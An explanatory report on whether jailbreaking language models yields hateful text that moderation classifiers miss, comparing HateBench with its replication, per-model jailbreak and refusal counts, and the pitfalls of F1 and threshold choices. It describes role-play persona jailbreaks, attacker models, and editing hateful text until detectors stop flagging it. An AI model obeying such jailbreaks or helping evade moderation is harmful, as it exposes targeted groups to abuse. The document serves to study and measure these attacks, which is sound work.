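# Whether jailbreaking makes language models produce hateful content that moderation classifiers miss

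## What the question asks and the terms it depends on

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them to refuse requests for hateful text. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model complies despite this training. Many of these companies, and many social platforms, also run moderation classifiers, which are separate programs that estimate how likely a text is to be hateful. A classifier may still flag the text that a successful jailbreak produces, because it receives only the finished text and no information about how it was produced.

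Developers trained most of these classifiers on posts by people, so they might miss hateful text from a jailbroken model if it looks unlike those posts. But a jailbroken model might also write cruder abuse than usual, which is the easiest kind to catch. The two studies that test the question most directly disagree. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that classifiers do about as well or slightly better on text from jailbroken models, while a replication, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), reports a consistent drop. Both measure this with F1, a score that combines the share of hateful texts a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are actually hateful. F1 can therefore fall even when a classifier catches a larger share of the hateful texts.

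### The terms

Hateful content, or hate speech, means text that attacks or demeans people for who they are. Shen and colleagues use the United Nations' definition, which lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, color, descent and gender but leaves the list open. For example, "Ruritanians are scum" is hateful because it demeans people for their (fictional) nationality, while "The Ruritanian government botched the flood relief" is not hateful because it criticizes a government for something it did. OpenAI's guide for developers classifies abuse of chess players as harassment rather than hate because they are not a protected group.

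*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out what it would normally refuse to provide. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to insult Ruritanians and it declines. The user then wraps the same request in a longer text designed to override the refusal, and the chatbot writes the insult. The reply to the plain request is ordinary output, and the reply to the wrapped request is jailbroken output. Both labels describe how the user asked, and output of either kind may or may not be hateful. Half of the requests that Shen and colleagues wrapped in jailbreaks were neutral or asked for something positive about a group.

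A refusal is a reply that declines a request, such as "I can't write insults about any nationality." Both main studies removed refusals before testing any classifier, and Shen and colleagues dropped 3,178 of 11,016 replies this way. OpenAI warns developers that a refusal can itself set off a classifier if it discusses the harmful material. Keeping refusals would therefore have added harmless but unusual texts to the results.

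A detector is any classifier that scores text for hate. OpenAI's omni-moderation, for example, returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for hate and a dozen other categories. The threshold is the score above which a detector flags a text, so a post that scores 0.42 is flagged at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5. Becker and colleagues found that the original study had used a threshold of 0.055 for an older OpenAI detector when selecting 120 hateful texts for one experiment, and a higher threshold when running the experiment. The change in threshold alone caused the detector to miss six of the 120 texts.

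The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example. A detector checks twenty posts about Ruritanians, ten hateful and ten harmless. It flags eight of the hateful posts and one of the harmless ones, perhaps a rude review of a Ruritanian restaurant.

- Recall is the share of the hateful posts that the detector flags: 80%.
- The two hateful posts it lets through are misses, so the miss rate is 20%. Recall and miss rate always add up to 100%.
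- The flag on the restaurant review is a false alarm, and the false-alarm rate is one in ten harmless posts, or 10%.
- The base rate is the share of hateful posts in the whole set: 50%.

Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same, and flagging everything gives 100% recall.

The base rate affects what share of a detector's flags are wrong. If the same detector checks 1,000 posts, of which ten are hateful, it still catches eight of the ten, but it also flags 10% of the 990 harmless posts, so 99 of its 107 flags are wrong. In the set of twenty, one flag in nine was wrong. The detector's recall is the same in both sets, and only the mix of posts differs. Since a jailbreak changes how much of a model's output is hateful, it changes the base rate, and any score that counts false alarms may change for that reason alone. Meta's *Community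 Standards Enforcement Report* tracks prevalence, a measure closely related to the base rate, for hateful conduct on its platforms.

### Where detectors sit

*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defenses against them, distinguishes input detection, which screens a chatbot user's input before the model runs, from output detection, which checks the reply before the user receives it. OpenAI lets developers request moderation of both the input and the output in a single call and returns a separate result for each. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, so a flag may lead to a block, a human review or no action.

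On social platforms, detectors screen posts whether a person or a model wrote them. The figures that platforms publish can mislead readers about how much hateful content is caught. Meta's proactive rate for hateful conduct is the share of the violating posts it acted on that it found before users reported them. This resembles recall but leaves out every post that nobody found, so a platform with a proactive rate of 95% could have a recall of 95% or 20%. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta has also moved away from proactive enforcement of all but its most serious policies, and it now removes far fewer Facebook posts for hateful content.

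Developers also use detectors before a model is released. Google has used Perspective, its own scoring service, to remove hate speech from training data, Shen and colleagues note, and OpenAI measured the toxicity of GPT-4 with its moderation classifier before launch. (Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.) Hate speech that a detector misses during filtering stays in the data used to train the next model, and misses during testing make a model look safer than it is. The testing problem matters more for this question, because if detectors did miss more of the hate that jailbreaks produce, a laboratory that used one to score its model's resistance to jailbreaks would undercount the failures.

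### Four claims in one

The statement that jailbreaking makes models produce hateful content that classifiers miss contains at least four claims:

1. Jailbreaks get models to write more hateful text.
2. Detectors catch a smaller share of that text than of hateful ordinary output.
3. They do so because jailbroken hate differs in kind, for instance by being less explicit.
4. The gap survives in deployed systems, with all their filters and human reviewers.

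Evidence for the claim about quantity does not support the claim about recall. Maple and colleagues put the same requests to eight models, first plainly and then inside jailbreaks, across eleven types of harm, including hate. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, although three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies when the requests were inside jailbreaks. The benchmark was not designed to measure how much of the additional unsafe material a moderation classifier would catch.

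If jailbreaking changes the kind of hateful content a model produces, classifiers' recall could rise or fall. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, separates explicit abuse, such as profanity and slurs, from implicit hostility, which relies on euphemism, sarcasm, metaphor and what the reader already knows. "Ruritanians are scum" is explicit. "Funny how the till comes up short whenever a Ruritanian is on shift" is implicit, because it contains no insult and leaves the reader to infer that Ruritanians steal. If jailbreaks produced more sentences like the one about the till, recall would probably fall. Shen and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks instead make models more openly toxic, which would make the hateful content easier to catch.

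Even a real drop in recall would not show that jailbreaking produces a different kind of hateful content, because detectors do much better on some models' writing than on others'. If most of the jailbroken hate in a test came from a model whose hateful writing detectors often miss, recall would drop for a reason that has little to do with jailbreaks.

Laboratory tests usually give one finished text to one detector. In a live product, the input filter can also check the jailbreak prompt, which may look far more suspicious than the model's reply. Becker and colleagues, summarizing other work, note that external content filters seem to make jailbreaks less successful in practice than in tests of the model alone. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) is of limited help because it reports tests run on the data available at the model's release in September 2024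 and covers no later datasets or models. Sample code in OpenAI's current guide pairs omni-moderation with GPT-6.2 Astra, which those tests could not have included.

### More misses without a higher miss rate

Suppose users send a model 2,000 plain requests and get 100 hateful texts back. A detector with 70% recall catches 70 of them and misses 30. The users then send the same 2,000 requests inside a jailbreak and get 1,000 hateful texts. The detector's recall is higher on these texts, at 92%, so it catches 920 and misses 80.

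The miss rate has fallen from 30% to 8%, while the number of misses has risen from 30 to 80. The jailbreak therefore produced more undetected hateful content, even though the classifier caught a larger share of the hateful content after the jailbreak than before it. Someone who reads only that the number of misses rose will probably conclude, wrongly in this example, that the jailbreak fooled the classifier.

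The arithmetic behind it is short. For any given way of asking,

share of requests that yield undetected hate = share that yield hate × miss rate.

If 5% of responses to plain requests are hateful and the classifier misses 30% of those, then 1.5% of all responses are hateful and missed. If the jailbreak raises the hateful share to 50% and the classifier misses 8% of those, the figure is 4%. The hateful share measures the model and the jailbreak, while the miss rate measures the classifier. Because hateful output grows tenfold in this example, the miss rate would have to fall from 30% to 3%, a recall of 97%, to keep the number of misses level.

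The count matters to people who receive the texts, since each of the 80 can hurt somebody. A team deciding whether to retrain its detector on jailbroken text needs the rate. The count is also weak evidence about detectors because anyone can raise it by sending more requests.

### What to compare jailbroken output with

A claim that classifiers miss more jailbroken hate needs a baseline, and studies use several. The baseline that fits the question is hateful output that the same models produce without a jailbreak, in answer to the same requests and classified at the same threshold. This comparison isolates the effect of the jailbreak as closely as possible. However, models often refuse the plain request, which leaves no ordinary text to compare with the jailbroken text. The ordinary hateful text that researchers do collect comes from models and requests where the safeguards were already weak,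 so it may not resemble what the other models would have written.

Comparing model output with hate that people wrote tests whether detectors trained on human posts also work on machine text, which is a different question from this report's. Shen and colleagues found that they mostly do. Perspective even scored higher on machine text, with an F1 of 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.679 on comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. The replication found the same pattern. But the model text in this comparison mixes ordinary and jailbroken output, and social media comments differ from chatbot replies in many ways besides who wrote them, so the result is little evidence about jailbreaks.

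A third comparison is with hateful text that someone deliberately wrote, or asked a model to write, in a subtle way. Such text shows where a detector is weak. In a small side experiment, Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for hateful text that detectors would miss. Some of the weaker detectors did worse on it, while OpenAI's classifier and TweetHate, an open-source detector trained on Twitter data, did about as well as before. Results were worse in later work that Becker and colleagues summarize, where many systems that catch explicit hate failed when the hostility took the form of a reasoned argument. If detectors miss far more of this material than of jailbroken output, then the main problem is subtlety, and jailbreaks matter to detection only to the extent that they produce subtle text.

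### Jailbreaking a model and editing its text

After a model has written something hateful, a person or a program can alter the text until a detector stops flagging it. This is often grouped with jailbreaking, but the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines them separately. It defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get round the restrictions on a model's outputs, and an adversarial example as a modified sample that makes a machine learning model err. The altered text fits the second definition, since the detector is the model that errs.

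The distinction between jailbreaking and editing matters because the most alarming figures in this literature come from editing. Shen and colleagues, who treat editing as a separate threat, report that their most effective method of altering hateful text got past each of three detectors about 97% of the time. They started with texts that all three detectors had already flagged as hate, so this figure is not a miss rate for jailbroken output.

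## How much hateful text jailbreaks add

The claim that jailbreaks increase the amount of hateful text has the strongest support of the four. In both main studies, requests inside a jailbreak produced hateful text several times as often as plain requests. But the size of the increase depends heavily on which models a study includes. In the replication, three of the four OpenAI models wrote no hateful text with or without a jailbreak.

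### How HateBench collected its texts

Shen and colleagues started from six one-line requests. Three ask a model to say something toxic, harmful or negative about a group of people. The other three ask it to say something good, something positive, or just something. The wording comes from a 2023 paper by Deshpande and colleagues on how toxic ChatGPT is when it plays a persona. Shen and colleagues kept the requests simple because they first wanted to see how detectors perform when nobody is trying to evade them.

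They filled in the names of 34 groups, which differ by race, religion, origin, gender, sexual orientation or disability, and sent the requests to six models. Two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The others, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, are small open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Each model received each request three times, since its replies vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers then repeated the whole exercise with the requests inside each of two jailbreaks, both of them role-play personas told to swear. That makes three conditions, one plain and two jailbroken:

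6 requests × 34 groups × 3 repeats × 6 models × 3 conditions = 11,016 texts.

Each model therefore produced 1,836 texts, 612 in response to plain requests and 1,224 in response to jailbroken ones. Members of the research team read every text and labeled it hateful, not hateful or a refusal.

A test of detectors needs the neutral and kind requests because, without harmless texts about the same groups, a detector that flagged every mention of gay people would look excellent. This is a real risk, since Shen and colleagues measured which words most influenced three of the detectors and found that "gay" had the most influence on all three.

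Including these requests also lowers the rates. Only half the requests invite hostile text, so a model that answered all of those with hate and the rest harmlessly would have a hate rate of 50%. A test made up entirely of hostile requests would probably give higher rates in every condition.

### Plain and jailbroken requests compared

The table gives the outcome of every request in both studies. The number of refusals is the total minus the hateful and non-hateful texts.

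| Study and condition | Texts | Hateful | Not hateful | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, plain | 3,672 | 340 (9.3%) | 2,051 (55.9%) | 1,281 (34.9%) |
| Shen and colleagues, jailbroken | 7,344 | 3,301 (44.9%) | 2,146 (29.2%) | 1,897 (25.8%) |
| Becker and colleagues, plain | 5,508 | 734 (13.3%) | 3,635 (66.0%) | 1,139 (20.7%) |
| Becker and colleagues, jailbroken | 11,016 | 4,320 (39.2%) | 2,264 (20.6%) | 4,432 (40.2%) |

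In the original study, jailbreaking raised the rate of hateful texts from 9.3% to 44.9%, a little under a fivefold increase. The jailbreaks yielded 3,301 hateful texts and the plain requests 340, but this nearly tenfold difference overstates the effect because the study used two jailbreaks and so made twice as many jailbroken requests. At the plain rate, the 7,344 jailbroken requests would have given 680 hateful texts, so the jailbreaks added about 2,600.

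Hateful replies rose by 36 percentage points under the jailbreaks, while harmless replies fell by 27 points and refusals by 9, so the jailbreaks did more than turn refusals into compliance. These are net changes across six very different models, and some of the harmless replies may have been polite ways of sidestepping a hostile request. Even so, the personas must have made some models write hateful text when nobody had asked for it. GPT-3.5 received 918 hostile requests across the three conditions and wrote 1,079 hateful texts, so at least 161 of those texts answered a neutral or kind request.

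The increase therefore combines two effects, because the jailbreaks both weakened the models' refusals and gave the models a foul-mouthed character to play. A jailbreak that got past the refusals without changing how the model talks might add less hateful text, or a different kind, but neither study's dataset includes such a jailbreak.

Jailbreaking also made the texts the detectors had to classify much more likely to be hateful. Excluding refusals, 14% of the texts produced without a jailbreak in the original study were hateful, compared with 61% of those produced with one. In the replication, the figures were 17% and 66%.

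### Why refusals rose in the replication

Becker and colleagues reused the six requests, the 34 groups and the two jailbreaks, and added three models to the original six. The new models were GPT-5-nano, a compact GPT-5 model from OpenAI; GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI; and Mistral-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Mistral AI. This produced 16,524 texts, too many to label by hand, so the team had another language model, GPT-5-mini, label most of them.

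The hateful share again rose under the jailbreaks, from 13.3% to 39.2%. The hateful texts were spread across the groups. Excluding refusals, the hateful share ranged from 39% of texts about visually impaired people to 55% of texts about non-Hispanic whites.

Refusals nearly doubled under the jailbreaks, from 20.7% to 40.2%, whereas in the original study they fell. Differences between the models explain most of this. The counts below are out of 1,836 texts per model, plain and jailbroken combined.

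| Model | Hateful, Shen and colleagues | Refusals, Shen and colleagues | Hateful, Becker and colleagues | Refusals, Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 335 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 789 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 693 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 339 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 319 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 703 | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
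| GPT-OSS | not tested | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |

The four OpenAI models account for 5,221 of the replication's 5,571 refusals. The other five models refused less than 4% of the time, and half of their output was hateful.

The four OpenAI models must have refused at least 4,082 of their 4,896 jailbroken requests, or 83%. This minimum assumes that they made all 1,139 refusals of plain requests recorded across the nine models. Only half of their jailbroken requests were hostile, so they must also have refused at least 1,634 neutral or kind ones, two thirds of the jailbroken requests of that type.

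The OpenAI models seem to have reacted to the jailbreak itself as well as to the request inside it. They would probably have refused a request for something good about Buddhists if it came inside a well-known jailbreak, though they would very likely have answered the same request asked plainly. Something similar may explain why three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe replies when requests came inside jailbreaks.

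By contrast, Mistral-Instruct refused only six of 1,836 requests and wrote 1,253 hateful texts, more than any other model in either study. Only 918 of the requests were hostile, so at least 335 of the hateful texts were responses to neutral or kind requests.

An average over these nine models describes none of them well. Among the six that wrote any hate, the rate rises from 20% for plain requests to 59% for jailbroken ones. Adding more models like GPT-5-nano would lower both figures, and adding more like Mistral-Instruct would raise at least the jailbroken figure. The threefold increase therefore reflects both the effect of jailbreaks and the choice of models.

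### How far the two studies can be compared

The results for the four older open-weight models are a reason not to read the fall from a fivefold increase to a threefold one as progress in safety. Becker and colleagues ran the same versions of Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT as the original study, with the same requests and jailbreaks, so the results should have been close if everything else had been equal. Instead, the four models' hateful texts rose from 2,241 to 3,346, or from 31% to 46% of their output, and their refusals fell from 2,054 to 344.

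Becker and colleagues could not explain the gap of 15 percentage points between the two runs of the same models, because the original team did not release the texts it had counted as refusals. The labeling may have caused it, since GPT-5-mini tends to call harmless texts hateful more often than it calls hateful texts harmless. Another possible cause is the program that generated the texts, which Becker and colleagues had to write from scratch. Comparisons between plain and jailbroken requests within one study are more reliable, because the same program generated both sets of texts and the same model labeled them.

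The changes in OpenAI's older models are harder to attribute to differences in method. GPT-4 went from 321 hateful texts to none, and a labeler that tends to label too many texts hateful would not produce a zero by mistake. Becker and colleagues think that both jailbreaks have stopped working on GPT-4 and one has stopped working on GPT-3.5.

### Hateful text without a jailbreak

How much hateful text jailbreaks add in practice also depends on what people could get without them. In the replication, plain requests produced 734 hateful texts, all from six models. Those models received 1,836 plain hostile requests, so up to 40% of them succeeded without a jailbreak. Someone who wants abusive text and can choose any model can start with one that rarely refuses.

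Whether a model has had safety training does not reliably predict whether it will write hateful text. Shen and colleagues note that Baichuan2's developers filtered harmful content and trained the model on human feedback. The model still wrote hundreds of hateful texts in both studies. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot change or withdraw the copies on users' own computers after a jailbreak becomes known.

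Some people avoid refusals by building a hateful model or configuring an existing one to be hateful. An early example is GPT-4chan, which its creator trained on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racism. Bots running it published 15,000 posts on the board in a single day, about a tenth of that day's total. Shen and colleagues also found custom versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's store that their makers had set up to produce hate. One wrote a hateful post when a user asked it only to "make a Facebook post".

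A working jailbreak may still let someone who has access only to a well-guarded chatbot produce a great deal of hateful text when they could otherwise produce none. It adds much less for someone who can run Mistral-Instruct at home. Both studies measure what happens per request, not how many people make such requests or which models they choose.

### Whether newer models are safe

Becker and colleagues conclude that newer models have safeguards that prevent them from generating harmful content, but their results support a narrower claim. Mistral-Instruct, one of the three models they added as recent, produced the most hateful text of any model. The models that produced none all came from OpenAI, so the results are at least as consistent with OpenAI's later models resisting these jailbreaks as with newer models resisting jailbreaks.

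The bigger problem is that both jailbreak prompts date from 2023. They come from *Do Anything Now*, an earlier study, also led by Shen, of jailbreaks that people were already using. Developers have had years to train their models against these prompts, so a failure to break a 2025 model with them is weak evidence that newer jailbreaks would fail too.

GPT-5-nano gave no hateful reply to 1,224 jailbroken requests. If those replies were independent of one another, the true rate of hateful replies for the two jailbreaks used would very probably be below 0.25%. Despite the large number of replies, this is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general, because only two were tested.

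The choice of jailbreak can greatly affect how safe a model looks. In the replication, GPT-3.5 wrote 455 hateful texts, although only one of the two jailbreaks still worked on it. If Becker and colleagues had tested only the other one, GPT-3.5 might have looked nearly as safe as GPT-4.

### What developers report about current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, includes a jailbreak test that avoids part of the replication's problem. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to train GPT-6 Astra. The new model refused most of these attacks, while two of its predecessors, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused fewer. OpenAI says this difference is to be expected because the attackers targeted earlier models.

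A model tends to look weak when tested with attacks newer than it is, and strong when tested with older ones. The replication's zeros for GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS came from attacks older than those models.

OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so its results do not directly show how often GPT-6 Astra would write hateful text. Better resistance in those areas may well carry over to hate, but acceptable and unacceptable text are harder to tell apart there. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, while a model has to be able to discuss prejudice, quote it and write fiction about it. Another of the card's tests, which uses forbidden requests that combine text and images, does include hate. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test but slightly worse on hate, by a margin that was not statistically significant.

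An older system card comes closer to the comparison this question needs. To test ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks, OpenAI inserted a known jailbreak into requests from its ordinary refusal test and had the same automated graders judge the replies. This holds the request and the grading constant, as HateBench does. The ordinary test has two scores for threatening hate, with 89.1% and 74.6% of replies rated not unsafe. Even at the higher score, about one reply in nine was rated unsafe without any jailbreak.

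These percentages are not comparable to HateBench's 9.3% for plain requests, because the requests are different and the graders apply OpenAI's policies rather than the United Nations definition. OpenAI also says that it built its main set of test conversations for GPT-6 Astra around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent normal use.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to a high share of single harmful requests. It also reports that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where it receives additional safety instructions, than through the developer interface without them. These results cover harmful requests in general, not hate specifically, but they suggest that a single hate rate for a model can mislead, because the same model may behave differently in two products.

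The success rate per request understates the chance that a user who keeps trying will eventually succeed. For this reason OpenAI also tests GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all of a given number of attempts. If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of drawing hateful text from a model on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. HateBench sent each request to each model only three times per condition, so a jailbreak with that success rate would have failed on all three attempts about 97% of the time.

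## How to measure what detectors miss

Both main studies use F1 to compare how well detectors work on ordinary and jailbroken output, but F1 depends on the share of texts that are hateful. In the original HateBench data, jailbreaking raised that share from 14% to 61%. A shift of this size can change a detector's F1 by almost 0.3 even if the detector catches the same proportion of hateful texts.

### The formulas

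If a hit is a hateful text that the detector flags and a correct pass is a harmless text that it leaves alone, the three basic rates are:

- recall, r = hits / (hits + misses)
- false-alarm rate, f = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes)
- precision, p = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the base rate, π, but precision does:

p = πr / (πr + f(1 − π))

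Hate-class F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2pr / (p + r), an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Substituting the formula for precision gives

hate-class F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + f(1 − π)).

*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives an equivalent formula. Dividing the top and bottom by π makes the role of the base rate easier to see:

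hate-class F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f(1 − π)/π)

The term f(1 − π)/π is the number of false alarms per hateful text in the set. When hateful texts are rarer, there are more harmless texts for each hateful one, so this term grows and F1 falls, unless the detector never raises a false alarm. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also derives this fall in F1 as the base rate drops.

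In the earlier Ruritanian example, the detector's F1 is 0.84 on the set of twenty posts and 0.14 on the set of 1,000, although its recall is the same on both.

Macro-F1 adds a second calculation, which treats the harmless texts as the class to find:

non-hate F1 = 2(1 − π)(1 − f) / ((1 − π)(2 − f) + π(1 − r))

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. Researchers often choose it because it gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. But Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro-F1 still changes with the base rate, because both F1 scores do. Opitz also points out that researchers use the name for a different metric, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and that the two can differ by as much as 0.5. The overall scores that Shen and colleagues published match the average of the two F1 scores.

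### The same detector at two base rates

OpenAI's text-moderation, the predecessor of omni-moderation, had a recall of 0.896 and a precision of 0.807 on HateBenchSet, the full set of texts that Shen and colleagues labeled. It therefore caught about 3,262 of the set's 3,641 hateful texts. Since these made up 80.7% of the texts it flagged, it must also have flagged about 780 of the 4,197 harmless texts, a false-alarm rate of 0.186.

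Suppose both rates were the same for ordinary and jailbroken output. They probably were not, but holding them fixed isolates the effect of the base rate.

| | Ordinary output | Jailbroken output |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 340 | 3,301 |
| Harmless texts | 2,051 | 2,146 |
| Base rate | 14.2% | 60.6% |
| Recall (held fixed) | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| False-alarm rate (held fixed) | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Hits | 305 | 2,958 |
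| False alarms | 381 | 399 |
| Precision | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Hate-class F1 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Non-hate F1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

For ordinary output, the formula for hate-class F1 gives

(2 × 0.142 × 0.896) / (0.142 × 1.896 + 0.186 × 0.858) = 0.59,

and for jailbroken output it gives

(2 × 0.606 × 0.896) / (0.606 × 1.896 + 0.186 × 0.394) = 0.89.

The detector misses 10.4% of the hateful texts in both conditions. It also raises nearly the same number of false alarms in both, because the two sets contain similar numbers of harmless texts. But false alarms outnumber hits in the ordinary set, while the jailbroken set has more than seven hits for every false alarm. This makes the F1 score much higher on the jailbroken set, so someone who saw only the F1 scores would wrongly conclude that the detector is much better at recognizing jailbroken hate.

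Equal F1 scores would be just as misleading. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.186, recall on jailbroken text could drop to 47% and hate-class F1 would still be 0.59, the same as for ordinary output. Macro-F1 is less sensitive, but recall could still fall from 90% to 70% without changing it. Recall, unlike F1, can therefore show whether detectors miss a larger share of jailbroken hate.

A detector that flagged every text regardless of its content would have a hate-class F1 of 0.25 on the ordinary set and 0.75 on the jailbroken one, so a score of 0.75 on the jailbroken set doesn't show that a detector can recognize hate. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that flagging everything maximizes F1 for a classifier that has no information about the texts.

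The base rate can change which detector looks best. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show this in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* with two classifiers whose F1 curves cross as the base rate changes, and HateBench contains a similar pair. TweetHate flags less text than text-moderation, with a recall of 0.808 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.085. If both detectors kept their overall recall and false-alarm rates, TweetHate would have the higher hate-class F1 on ordinary output, 0.70 to 0.59, but text-moderation would lead on jailbroken output, 0.89 to 0.87.

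Opitz recommends macro recall, the average of the recall for each class, as a score that does not depend on the base rate. For text-moderation, macro recall is 0.855 in both conditions, the average of 0.896 and 0.814. But a drop in false alarms can offset a rise in misses in this average, so for this question it is better to report recall and the false-alarm rate separately.

### The two studies use different F1 scores

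Shen and colleagues say they report macro-F1, whereas Becker and colleagues, in their replication, define F1 as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is hate-class F1. The results for LFTW, an open-source detector from Meta, confirm the difference. Both papers report a precision of 0.793 and a recall of 0.845 for LFTW on HateBenchSet, but the original paper reports an F1 of 0.825, which matches macro-F1, and the replication reports 0.818, which matches the harmonic mean.

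That gap is small because nearly half of HateBenchSet is hateful. In their replication, Becker and colleagues report an F1 of 0.844 for TweetHate and call the difference of 0.02 from the original 0.864 acceptable. Their result converts to a macro-F1 of 0.858, so most of the difference comes from the formula. The two scores diverge much more when hateful texts are rarer. With text-moderation's rates, they would be 0.15 apart on ordinary output, so the two studies' F1 scores for that condition can't safely be compared.

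### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold tends to raise both recall and false alarms because its scores for hateful and harmless texts overlap. For example, a mild insult may score lower than an affectionate sentence full of swearing.

TweetHate's results on HateBenchSet illustrate this trade-off. Its recall rose from 0.808 in the original study to 0.825 in the replication, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 0.085 to 0.112. In the replication, the detector caught about 62 more hateful texts and flagged about 113 more harmless ones. The threshold may not be the only thing that changed, because the replication's threshold was supposed to maximize F1 but gave a slightly lower hate-class F1 than the original's.

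Shen and colleagues did not state their thresholds in the paper. Becker and colleagues worked them out from the released data by finding the lowest score among the texts that each detector had labeled hateful and the highest score among the rest. They then calculated F1 across the range of possible thresholds and found that detectors differ greatly in how much the choice matters:

- TweetHate, LFTW and the two versions of Detoxify, an open-source library, have a broad plateau, so moving the threshold changes F1 only slightly.
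- Perspective and omni-moderation have a clear peak with steeper sides, because more of their scores lie in the middle of the range.
- HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain, two smaller open-source detectors, do well only within a narrow range and drop sharply outside it.

For two detectors, the best thresholds that Becker and colleagues found were far from the original ones, much lower for BERT-HateXplain and much higher for text-moderation. If either detector's recall differs between the studies, the reason may therefore be the threshold rather than jailbreaks.

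For their own results, Becker and colleagues used the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1 on the test data. This makes the detectors look better than they are, because part of a threshold's success on one set of texts is luck that will not carry over to new ones. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) list this practice among ten common pitfalls and recommend choosing the threshold on a separate validation set.

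In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024), Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this bias in a medical test. They pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies, treated them as a complete population and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. Choosing the best cutoff within each sample overstated the test's recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. With a cutoff fixed in advance, the average recall was within one point of the true value at every sample size.

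Only about a tenth of those people had depression, so a sample of 1,000 contained roughly 100 cases. HateBenchSet has 3,641 hateful texts, and the bias from luck is probably smaller still, at least for the detectors with a broad plateau. (Levis and colleagues maximized the sum of recall and the share of healthy people correctly cleared, rather than F1, so their figures are only a rough guide.)

The mix of texts used for tuning is a bigger concern. Jailbroken output makes up 91% of the hateful texts in HateBenchSet but only about half of the harmless ones. If jailbroken and ordinary hate tend to get different scores, a threshold tuned on the whole set therefore suits jailbroken hate better.

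The best threshold for F1 also depends on the base rate. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that 30% of texts scored 0.3 are hateful, the best threshold is half the highest F1 the detector can reach. If the highest F1 is 0.9, for example, the best threshold is 0.45. A threshold that maximizes F1 on a set where 46% of texts are hateful may be a poor choice for a platform where hateful posts are rare. At text-moderation's false-alarm rate of 0.186, a platform with one hateful post per thousand would get about 186,000 false alarms per million posts and catch about 900 of the 1,000 hateful ones. Few platforms could handle that many false alarms, so they would raise the threshold and accept a lower recall.

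### A sounder design

A fair test would send the same requests to the same models with and without a jailbreak, and compare recall within each model before averaging. Suppose a detector catches 95% of model A's hateful texts and 70% of model B's, whether or not the request contains a jailbreak. If A writes 20% of the hateful texts produced without a jailbreak and 80% of those produced with one, the detector's overall recall rises from 75% to 90%, even though the jailbreak made no text easier to catch. Giving each model the same weight in both conditions removes this effect.

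The researchers would also need to choose a fixed false-alarm rate. They might let a detector flag 5% of harmless texts, find the threshold that achieves this on a separate set of texts, and then measure recall at that threshold. Arp and colleagues likewise advise concentrating on false-alarm rates low enough to be practical. The texts in the separate set should come from different requests, because three replies by the same model to the same request may be nearly identical.

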